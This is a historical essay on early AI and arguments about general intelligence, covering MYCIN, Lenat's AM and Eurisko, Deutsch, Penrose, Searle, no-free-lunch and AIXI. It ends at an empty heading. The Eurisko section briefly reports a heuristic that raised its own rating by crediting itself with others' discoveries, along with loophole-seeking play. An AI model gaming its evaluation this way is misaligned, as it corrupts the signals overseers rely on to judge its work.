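According to Wang, mainstream AI gradually moved from general systems to special-purpose ones in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because researchers had recognised how hard the general problem was. Many of the new programs were expert systems, which combine stored facts with the rules of thumb of human specialists. Newell traces them to a growing belief that intelligence lies more in large amounts of specific knowledge than in search.

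The best-known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and, later, on meningitis. It had several hundred rules. One was that if a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then the organism is *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.7.

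MYCIN worked backwards from the question. To identify the organism, it collected every rule whose conclusion names an organism and checked their conditions one by one. If a condition was not yet settled, it searched for other rules that could settle it, and if there were none, it prompted the doctor for the answer. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN multiplied the second rule's certainty by the difference between 1 and the first rule's certainty, then added the result to the first. Rules with certainties of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. The doctor could ask why a piece of information was needed, and MYCIN would display the rule it was working on.

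MYCIN did very well in its field. In a study published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had proposed them. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's proposals. Acceptance rates for the nine human prescribers, who ranged from a student to Stanford faculty members, were between 30 per cent, for the student, and 62.5 per cent.

MYCIN failed on problems just outside its field, and it gave no sign of failing. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). Given the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration by then. A medical student who knew far less about antibiotics would have asked how the patient was doing, but MYCIN had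 no rule about dehydration and did not represent how a patient's condition changes over time.

People called this brittleness. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat gave a reason to expect it when he described heuristics as "compiled hindsight" (Lenat, in *The Nature of Heuristics*). A rule of thumb summarizes past cases, so it works only while new cases resemble them. The specialists who wrote MYCIN's rules could leave out almost everything they knew about people because the doctors using it would supply that knowledge, but MYCIN had no rule for detecting when the doctors had not supplied it.

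The part of MYCIN that chained rules together contained nothing about bacteria, so it could be reused for other subjects. William van Melle, also at Stanford, removed the medical knowledge and called what remained EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". EMYCIN kept the backward reasoning, the arithmetic of certainties, the explanations, and the tools for entering new rules. Others used it to build PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, and SACON, which advised engineers on how to analyse structural stresses. Both worked, and EMYCIN saved their builders a lot of programming.

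But the medical rules were no help with stresses in an aircraft wing, so somebody had to sit down with an engineer and write new ones. EMYCIN also suited only problems in which a user supplies evidence and the system reaches a conclusion its builders have provided for. It was little use for planning or design. As with GPS, the method was general, but people had to supply everything else afresh. Newell noted that expert systems still used search, except where the problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge that people had put in.

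### AM and the rediscovery of arithmetic

If programs lacked heuristics, a program might find its own. Lenat's first attempt, a program called AM that he finished in 1976, looked for new concepts in mathematics, not proofs. According to his 1977 paper, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics for defining and studying new concepts.

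AM kept a list of small tasks, each with reasons in its favour, and worked on whichever had the highest priority. A typical task was to find a generalisation of the prime numbers, because primes had turned out to be useful. AM then used the relevant heuristics to suggest definitions, look for examples, and add tasks to the list. It rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour.

AM reached the primes, for example, by starting with sets. It arrived at a notion of number by ignoring everything about a collection except its length. It then found addition and multiplication, and a heuristic for examining inverses led it from multiplying numbers to splitting them into factors. Another heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. Having exactly one divisor is uninteresting because only 1 does, but the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM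 went on to conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It also found a use for Goldbach's conjecture. Since each even number in the range is a sum of two primes, adding two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees can approximate any angle up to 180 degrees to within one degree.

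Much of the rest was worthless. For example, AM invented an operation that checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, true or false, into a set. AM's successes also depended partly on the concepts it started with. In *EURISKO* (1983), a later paper on AM's successor, Lenat attached little significance to the discovery of arithmetic, because AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to an arithmetical operation.

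AM also gradually stopped making progress. It had entered number theory, a field its starting concepts did not mention, with heuristics written for sets. A person who moves into a new field picks up new rules of thumb there. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed AM's ultimate limitation to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

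### Eurisko

Lenat designed Eurisko to revise its own heuristics. He stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so that heuristics could work on heuristics. In one case, Eurisko detected that a rule had often succeeded and tried to generalise it by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but the rule was never relevant. Eurisko deleted it, wrote and tested several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one that forbids this kind of change to a heuristic's conditions.

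Letting a program rewrite its own rules had odd results. One early heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat could not see why. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put some code where Eurisko could not change it, much as Samuel had fixed one term of his scoring formula to stop his program from learning the wrong goal.

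Lenat reports very uneven results in eight fields. In set theory and number theory, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts, evaluated another thousand in 500 hours of running, and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were useful new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using the inverse even once, which Eurisko had learned from the fact that multiplying is quick and factorising is slow. But none of the eleven was a powerful heuristic specific to number theory. Lenat suspected that great minds had already found everything worth finding in the area, or that he had organised the mathematics too rigidly.

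Eurisko did better at chip design. It combined regions of different semiconducting materials and worked out what each device would do, and it soon reinvented a standard transistor and the silicon diode. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer who advised on the project, thought it was working at too low a level, so the team changed how it described the devices. Eurisko's heuristics about symmetry then led almost at once to a small device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR simultaneously. Only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as long as designing the fleets that made Eurisko famous.

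Those were for a tournament of the science-fiction wargame *Traveller*. Each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules about weapons, armour, fuel and so on. With about 50 parameters per ship and up to 100 different ships, nobody could try all possible fleets. The battles are tactically simple, so the better design usually wins. Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game or seen it played.

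Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko changed the design, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one, and tried to work out a general rule that would have favoured the winner. The changes were random at first, but patterns emerged, such as that more ships were better and that heavier armour was worth a loss of agility. A broader rule was that the right choice was nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. Other ideas came by accident. In one battle the losing side's only survivor was a tiny lifeboat that was too hard to hit, so Eurisko put an unhittable ship in its fleet. It then designed a gunship useful only against such ships, in case an opponent had the same idea.

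The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Nearly everyone else at the 1981 tournament brought about twenty large ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships against 15 after the first exchange of fire and 46 against 1 after the fourth. Most opponents resigned early, and Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, which ruined many of its best designs, but it won again in 1982 with a very fast fleet that had no armour.

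Lenat deserves some of the credit for this impressive victory. He looked through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40, and said neither could have won alone. He also said that most of the discoveries were loopholes in the rules. One, which would be no use to a real navy, relied on a rule that a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm.

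Most of Eurisko's general heuristics about *Traveller* did survive the change of rules, and the one about near extremes quickly produced a ship that decided the 1982 final. That was transfer between two versions of the same game. Go is a better example, because Lenat's team had given Eurisko a few general strategies, such as the feint and the trap, with chess and bridge in mind, and whoever entered them did not know the rules of Go. Eurisko still found specialised forms of them for Go, though it never played very well. It applied the strategies to a new game, but a person had generalised them, so the program did only half of what transfer requires.

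Lenat listed what makes a field suitable for this kind of discovery. It should be little explored, the program must be able to run experiments in it, and the language for describing it must be natural. Of Eurisko's fields, the wargame and chip design fit best, and they were also the fields where it had found both valuable concepts and useful heuristics. Lenat admitted that this was circular, because he had derived the list from those experiences.

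### Why AM worked

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined Lenat's published account of AM. They complained that AI had too many large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content nobody had stated clearly. Lenat had described AM's control structure as very simple, with the program taking the top task from its list and trying to carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna found that the published rules did not account for everything AM was supposed to have done. Some rules used vague terms, such as "structurally similar", without defining them, and other important work seemed to happen in code that Lenat had not explained. It was therefore hard to tell whether AM had made its discoveries using general heuristics or procedures suited to those particular discoveries.

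Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They did not concede that Lenat had rigged the program, but their new explanation of its success is in some ways more deflating. They said AM had really explored short programs in Lisp, the language in which Lenat had written its concepts, rather than mathematics, and that short Lisp programs are unusually likely to mean something mathematical.

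AM got from lists to numbers by deleting part of a short Lisp test for whether two lists are equal. The test checks that their first items are equal, then applies itself to the remainders until the lists run out. Without the check on first items, the test ignores what the lists contain and succeeds whenever both run out at the same time. This blind deletion turned "equal" into "equally long", which is a small step from the concept of number. Lenat gives another example, in which AM replaced "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets and got the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

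This also explains why AM produced fewer useful results as it went on. Its early definitions were a couple of lines long, and a random change to two lines of Lisp often yields something useful. Later definitions ran to half a page, and changing those mostly produced rubbish. Eurisko took so long to build for the same reason. Lenat had assumed in 1976 that AM's methods would work on heuristics just as they worked on sets, but the results were repeatedly terrible because many of the heuristics contained blocks of code more than a page long. He made progress only by inventing a new notation, which gave each action that many heuristics shared, such as printing something at the end, its own labelled place. This shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and small changes then began to produce sensible heuristics.

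So AM resembles the learner that could consider only formulas of the form *ax* + *by*. A good part of the discovery came from the notation people had chosen before the program started, and they had to find another when the subject changed. Lenat hoped that programs could find new notations too, but Eurisko only rarely defined new labelled places for itself.

In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase, who was rebuilding Eurisko at MIT, observed that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". He agreed that discovery depends on a close match between notation and meaning, and credited Lenat with returning to AM's problems when AI researchers usually left a project alone after its moment of fame. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was harsher in a message to an online discussion group. He noted that the explanation had shifted from the heuristics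 to the notation, and called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes. The two judgements are compatible. Lenat and Brown's account is plausible and fits both AM's decline and Eurisko's slow start, but it was made after the fact. Rerunning AM with most of its heuristics removed, to see whether it still found the primes, would have tested the explanation directly.

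Lenat's programs also lacked common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a formal language, so that programs could use it when their specialised rules did not apply. Wang quotes the project's expectation that it would need at least a million facts, on subjects ranging from weather and money to health care and politics. The project directly challenged Dreyfus's claim that nobody could ever finish such a list.

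## Whether computation is enough in principle, 1961 to 2012

The shortcomings of GPS, MYCIN and AM show the limits of those programs, but somebody could always write a better one. In the same decades, philosophers, physicists and mathematicians argued about whether any program could be general.

### Symbols and search

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, argued that a program could solve problems it was not programmed for. They began with the physical symbol system, a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and can create, change, copy and delete those expressions. An expression designates a thing if having the expression lets the system affect the thing or behave in a way that depends on the thing. The General Problem Solver, for example, had an expression for the position of each disk in the Tower of Hanoi, and its next move depended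 on those positions. The system must also be able to carry out processes that its own expressions describe, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system can be generally intelligent if it has the right organisation. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon wanted the hypothesis to cover the whole range of human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

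Newell and Simon stressed that their hypothesis was not a theorem and could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for without identifying the germ behind each disease. They also distinguished it from the argument that a universal machine can carry out any specified computation. The hypothesis adds a claim about how an intelligent machine must be organised.

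Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence was twenty years of programs that played games, proved theorems or interpreted scenes. Their evidence that symbol systems are necessary was the success of programs that modelled how people solve problems, some based on recordings of people thinking aloud, and the lack of any equally specific rival hypothesis. The programs were weak evidence of generality, because each worked in its own field, and adding programs for more fields does not produce a single system that can enter a new field. The lack of rivals was a fair point in 1975 but did not last. Rosenbloom and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, judge that evidence from neural networks, among other things, has weakened the hypothesis, though nothing satisfactory has replaced it. Neural networks mainly threaten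 the claim of necessity. They run on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems, so their successes do not count against sufficiency.

In the lecture, Newell and Simon also hypothesised that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. They defined a problem as a test that recognises a solution and a generator that proposes candidates. To solve 5*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 12, a program could try one number after another. A better generator subtracts 2*x* from both sides, then subtracts 3, then divides by 3, and arrives at *x* = 3 without any wrong attempts. Newell and Simon therefore did not measure intelligence by the amount of search. Chess programs of the time examined up to a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred, because they could recognise about 50,000 patterns.

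A generator can reduce search only if the solutions follow a pattern it can detect. Newell and Simon pointed out that if the solutions are scattered at random, no system can be more intelligent than any other at finding them, though one may be luckier.

They also said that a system needs a way of representing a problem before it can search for a solution, and that how it could produce one for a new situation was an open research question. Their example was the checkerboard with two missing corners, where the trick is to count the colours of the squares. They suspected that finding such a representation might also be a search, through possible representations, but said that almost nobody had explored this. For GPS, people had supplied the representations.

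### Deutsch's argument from physics

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, offered a reason to think a general program exists, and his reason does not depend on the record of any AI program. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed as a physical counterpart to the Church–Turing thesis that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. People now call this the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. According to the encyclopedia entry *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, Stephen Wolfram had stated a similar principle in February 1985.

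Deutsch applied the principle to AI in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which appeared in abridged form at the Oxford Martin School (2012). Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A human brain is a physical object, and the laws of physics govern everything it does.
2. Whatever those laws require a physical object to do, some program on a universal computer can imitate in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
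3. So some program can imitate a person's brain, including while that person works out how to solve a problem in an unfamiliar field.
4. A program that reaches the same solutions as the person, from the same information, is as general as the person.
5. So some program is an AGI.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which the 1985 paper supports only in part. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics, because their states form a continuum and outnumber the machine's possible inputs. He then designed a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any system whose state space has a finite number of dimensions. So quantum theory is compatible with the principle. He wrote that the question of whether nature obeys it had to remain open until people understood the universe better, though he thought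 the little they knew was encouraging. For example, work on black holes suggested that a region with a limited surface area can have only finitely many distinguishable states.

By 2012 Deutsch was less guarded, writing that the universality of computation had been a guess until he proved it in the 1980s (full essay, quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*). This overstates the result. In *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, Nielsen (2015) reported that nobody had yet derived the principle from the laws of physics, even in a weaker form that requires only approximate simulation. Physicists had shown how to simulate some simple quantum field theories efficiently, but not the full Standard Model of particle physics. They had no complete analysis for general relativity, and no accepted theory of quantum gravity to simulate.

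These gaps probably matter very little for brains, though they matter a great deal for the evaporation of black holes. As far as anyone knows, brains work by chemistry and electrical signals at body temperature, which well-tested physics covers. An approximate simulation should also be enough, because a brain keeps working despite constant small disturbances. The sceptic's case would be no stronger if brains used quantum effects, because Deutsch's quantum computer can do some things faster than a Turing machine but computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers.

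The conclusion still depends on a physical premise, which critics still disputed in 2026. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that universality proves some program meets the criteria for an AGI. He was more cautious in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, where he said nobody can prove that simulating a human brain is possible without doing it or producing a design that provably works, but that anyone who calls it impossible must explain why. The more cautious version is better. If the brain follows the physics that people have tested, a general program exists, and a sceptic has to name the part of the brain that does not follow that physics.

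### Why Deutsch doesn't count narrow AI as progress

Deutsch thinks an AGI must be a program, but he does not see each better program as a step towards one. In the 2012 essay he wrote that the field had made no progress whatever in six decades.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) Deutsch used chess to explain why. A chess program has a fixed goal and a tree of possible continuations far too large to search in full. By his account, every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to fewer branches. An AGI could instead play for the most interesting position, give up chess, or invent another game. In his view, then, improving a chess program means excluding more of the thoughts that a general thinker must be able to have. He also did not expect programmers to reach generality by adding one predetermined function after another.

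Deutsch takes his positive account from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Deutsch argues that nobody can specify this ability in the usual way, by stating which outputs are acceptable. Someone who specified a program to explain dark matter this way would have to write down the acceptable explanations first. They would then already have the explanations, and the program could not produce a new one.

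A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that no such list is necessary, because a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against the data. Another answered that this would take far too long to be workable. Both are right, because in Newell and Simon's terms the programmer can supply a test but not a good generator. Deutsch would add that no test for explanations is complete, since many bad explanations fit the data.

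Deutsch also argues that a creative program cannot be obedient. In the conversation with Walker, he imagined asking someone in 1900 what knowledge would be needed to generate plentiful electricity in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. A machine limited to the ideas that seemed relevant in 1900 could never have invented nuclear power, and Deutsch thinks any such limit will eventually block the solution to some problem.

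The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but asked why it would also need unrestricted goals. A system could be free to look for a cure in any way and still have no other goal. Deutsch answered that a creative system has to choose between conflicting aims, such as whether to pursue steam or solar power, and will get stuck if it can't revise the values it uses to choose. Pinker's argument is stronger, because a system can switch between steam and solar power without being able to abandon the task of generating electricity. The uranium example shows only that nobody should fix in advance which ideas a general system may consider.

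Pinker also saw no practical reason to want one system that does everything, since specialised tools are usually more efficient. Deutsch replied that washing machines once had purpose-built circuits, until general-purpose chips became so cheap that it made more sense to program one. That is a good reason to expect general-purpose hardware, but the program running on a washing machine's chip is still narrow.

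### Gödel's theorem and the mind

Other people denied that any program could match a human mind. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known mathematical case in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has some true statement it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a machine running a program corresponds to a formal system, and that a person can see that the statement the machine cannot prove is true. He concluded that no machine is a complete model of a mind.

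The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One of his versions starts with a hypothetical program *P* that contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given another program and a number, *P* stops only if it establishes that the other program will run forever on that number.

1. Number all the programs that take a single number as input.
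2. Asking *P* about program *n* running on the number *n* is itself a computation that depends only on *n*. So it is somewhere on the list, say as program *k*.
3. Now ask *P* about program *k* running on the number *k*. That computation is the very one *P* is carrying out.
4. If *P* stopped, it would have established that this computation never stops, which would be false. So if *P* makes no mistakes, it never stops.
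5. Program *k* therefore runs forever on *k*. *P* cannot establish this, but a person who follows the argument can.

Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is not computable. He looked for its source in a future theory of quantum gravity, and thought that quantum-gravitational effects might occur inside brain cells. If he is right, the second step of Deutsch's argument is false.

The weak point is the phrase "if *P* makes no mistakes". *P* can derive by the same reasoning that, if it makes no mistakes, program *k* runs forever on *k*. To do better than *P*, a person has to know that *P* makes no mistakes. That is easy to know for a short program but not for one that captures everything a mathematician does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made essentially this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper came out.

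People cannot guarantee that their own reasoning is sound. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he considered evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so people would be in much the same position if they were programs. Lucas replied that people correct their contradictions when they find them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. But a program can revise its beliefs too. In a 1995 reply to Penrose, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that assuming we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction even if the mind is not a program.

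Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show some part of cognition to be uncomputable. Lucas and Penrose offered arguments of this kind, but none has been as widely accepted as Turing's results about computability. Even a successful argument would leave most of the dispute over generality unresolved. Proving that mathematicians can recognise some truths that a given program cannot would not show that a program prepared for chess and medicine could never learn plumbing.

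### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he assembles answers by following the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

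A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this assumes its own conclusion, since the memorised program might understand Chinese even if the man running it does not. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

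Whoever is right about understanding, Searle's argument does not bear on whether a program can solve problems. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone passes in a question in Chinese about repairing an unfamiliar pump, and a native speaker could work out the repair, the room must also produce a correct repair. Anyone who says that no rule book could do this because the problem takes real understanding is rejecting a premise of Searle's thought experiment.

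Searle often said that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. But some simulations are examples of the thing they simulate. Rapaport points out that a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach really writes music, even if the music is bad. Likewise, a solution to an equation or a working repair solves the problem whether or not the system that found it understood anything.

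Searle had observed that people used to compare the mind to steam engines and telegraphs, and he thought the computer was another such metaphor. In the essay at the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch replied that it is not a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from known physics. That is a fair reply to that complaint, since nobody can make a telegraph imitate every physical object. But it does not answer the Chinese Room, because Searle could accept that a program can imitate everything a brain does and still deny that the program understands.

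### No free lunch

If some programs can be general, there is a mathematical limit on what "general" can mean. Suppose there are three possible inputs, A, B and C, and the right output for each is either 0 or 1. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A learner sees the right outputs for A and B and has to predict the one for C. One learner, the copier, predicts that C's output will match B's. Another, the contrarian, predicts that it won't.

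| Output for A | Output for B | Output for C | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each is right four times out of eight. For any outputs on A and B, exactly two functions fit, one giving 0 for C and the other giving 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all the functions, every learner therefore scores one half on inputs it has not seen. David Wolpert proved general results of this kind for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved similar ones for search in 1997. People call them no-free-lunch theorems. Newell and Simon's remark about randomly scattered solutions is an informal version.

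The theorems rule out a learner that does better than chance across all conceivable problems, counted equally. They are no argument against an AGI as general as a person, because they apply to people too. Almost all possible functions have no pattern, and nobody faces problems drawn at random from all possible functions. A general system needs only to do well on the kinds of problem the world contains. But it can do this only if it prefers some of the functions that fit its data to others, and that preference has to suit the world. The adding learner that considered only formulas of the form *ax* + *by* had a strong preference of this sort, which suited only addition.

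One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that a system can get around the theorems by learning from past problems. That works only if the world has regularities that make new problems resemble old ones, which is a further assumption, though a very safe one. If every possible sequence of problems were equally likely, experience with earlier problems would not help with later ones.

### A general problem-solver that nobody can run

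The American researcher Ray Solomonoff had proposed a very broad preference in 1964. His method gives a weight to every program that could have produced the data so far, with shorter programs getting more. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict what comes next, the method adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible continuation.

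Deutsch wrote in his essay that he had seen thousands of dates that began with 19, yet was not surprised when they started to begin with 20. He took this to show that people do not get their theories by extrapolating from experience. A LessWrong commenter replied that the years from 1900 to 1999 also contain evidence of how counting works. Suppose only two programs fit those years. One adds 1 each time and is 20 bits long. The other adds 1 but goes back to 1900 after 1999, and the extra instruction makes it 24 bits long. The first gets 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the second, so Solomonoff's method gives the year 2000 a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent. The method extrapolates from the rule behind the dates, not just from their first two digits. This does not answer another of Deutsch's objections, that most thinking is not prediction at all.

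Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, his method's total expected error, suitably measured, stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the data continue. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the process. So the method will eventually learn any computable regularity without being told which field the data come from.

Prediction is not yet problem-solving, because a problem-solver also has to act. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's weights with planning in a model called AIXI, which he introduced in 2000 and developed in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. At step *k*, with *m* as the last step, it chooses:

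*a*ₖ = argmax(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and the brackets after each sign show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program *q* that produces exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ when a universal machine runs it on the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. Each *q* is a possible account of how the world works. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, calculates each plan's expected total reward, and takes the first action of the best plan. The alternation of sums and maxima resembles the minimax search in Samuel's checkers program, except that AIXI averages over possible worlds, while Samuel's program assumed its opponent would make the reply that was worst for it.

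For example, suppose only two worlds are possible, one step remains, and AIXI can pull a left or a right lever. In the world with a 3-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the world with a 5-bit program, the left gives nothing and the right gives 3. The worlds' weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The weighted reward is 1 × 1/8 = 4/32 for pulling left and 3 × 1/32 = 3/32 for pulling right, so AIXI pulls left. If more steps remained and the left lever gave nothing, AIXI would rule out the 3-bit world and pull right from then on.

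AIXI is a serious answer to the claim that the idea of a general problem-solver makes no sense. Its definition does not mention chess, bacteria or any other field. It also bears on Deutsch's dispute with Pinker. AIXI pursues a reward that somebody else has fixed, which Deutsch thinks would cripple a general thinker, yet it can consider any computable idea, including uranium if the world's physics is computable. So a fixed goal is at least consistent with an unrestricted range of ideas when computing power is unlimited.

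But no computer can run AIXI exactly. To find every program that fits its experience, it would have to determine which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without doing so, and Turing's results rule out a general method for that. A real program can get closer by trying more candidates for longer, but in general it cannot compute how close it is.

Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for a time *t* at every step. This version is computable, but each step takes time of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. With a limit of only 100 bits, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a much cruder approximation that could run on an ordinary computer. It learned several small tasks, including noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player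 sees only part of the maze. Like GPS, it used one method in several domains, but it did not need a person to describe the rules of each. The researchers chose its settings for each task, and it started afresh every time, so it did not transfer anything it had learned from one task to another.

AIXI also has a conceptual weakness. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so even this ideal problem-solver needs its author to choose beforehand the universal machine that defines the weights. The choice matters less and less to Solomonoff's predictions as data accumulate, but it can permanently affect an agent that acts. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice can make AIXI assign such high probability to disaster if it departs from some useless routine that it never tries anything else, and so never gets the evidence that would correct the error.

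### From existence to discovery

Neither Deutsch's argument nor AIXI gives people a program they can use. If the physics holds, Deutsch's argument establishes that a program that imitates a brain exists, but writing that particular program would require a detailed description of a brain. Deutsch said in the conversation with Walker that once computers are large enough, the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program.

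In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that is certain to find a program for any problem whose solutions a computer can check, if such a program exists. It runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. If a program of ℓ bits would solve the problem in *t* steps, the whole search takes roughly *t* × 2^ℓ steps. For a program of 20 bits, the search is about a million times slower than running the right program. For one of 300 bits, the length of about 38 characters of text, the factor is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

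Levin's method also needs a test that a computer can apply. Such a test is easy to write for a single equation, but Deutsch denies that anyone has one for general intelligence. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he argued that Turing's imitation game needs a judge who can already think, and that a program that fools the judge for longer is not necessarily closer to being a person. He therefore expected that programmers would have to give up their usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

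He nonetheless thought it plausible that only a single idea was missing. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, he argued, so the information that makes the difference must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if general intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees already have three, the genetic difference contains only the fourth. One idea might be enough for somebody who could already write a program with all the abilities of a chimpanzee, but nobody could do that in 2012.

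Evolution is the one search that everyone agrees has produced general intelligence. It had no specification of a thinker and nobody to judge the results. Natural selection kept partial improvements that were useful for something else, and built on them. It could not have tried the alternatives one by one, as Levin's search does, because the human genome contains about six billion bits. People could search for a general program as evolution did if narrow abilities can serve as partial improvements, but Deutsch denies that they can.

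## The AGI mailing list dispute over programs, 2002 to 2013

Deutsch and Penrose disagreed about whether a general program exists. Many subscribers to the AGI mailing list were trying to write one, and for years they argued with a member who thought no ordinary program could be general. Subscribers included both amateurs and researchers. A writer on the blog of APIContext, a software company, remembers most of the discussion there and on a related list as little more than hobbyist. But a few people, such as Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Marcus Hutter, were attempting something more substantial.

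### Where the vocabulary came from

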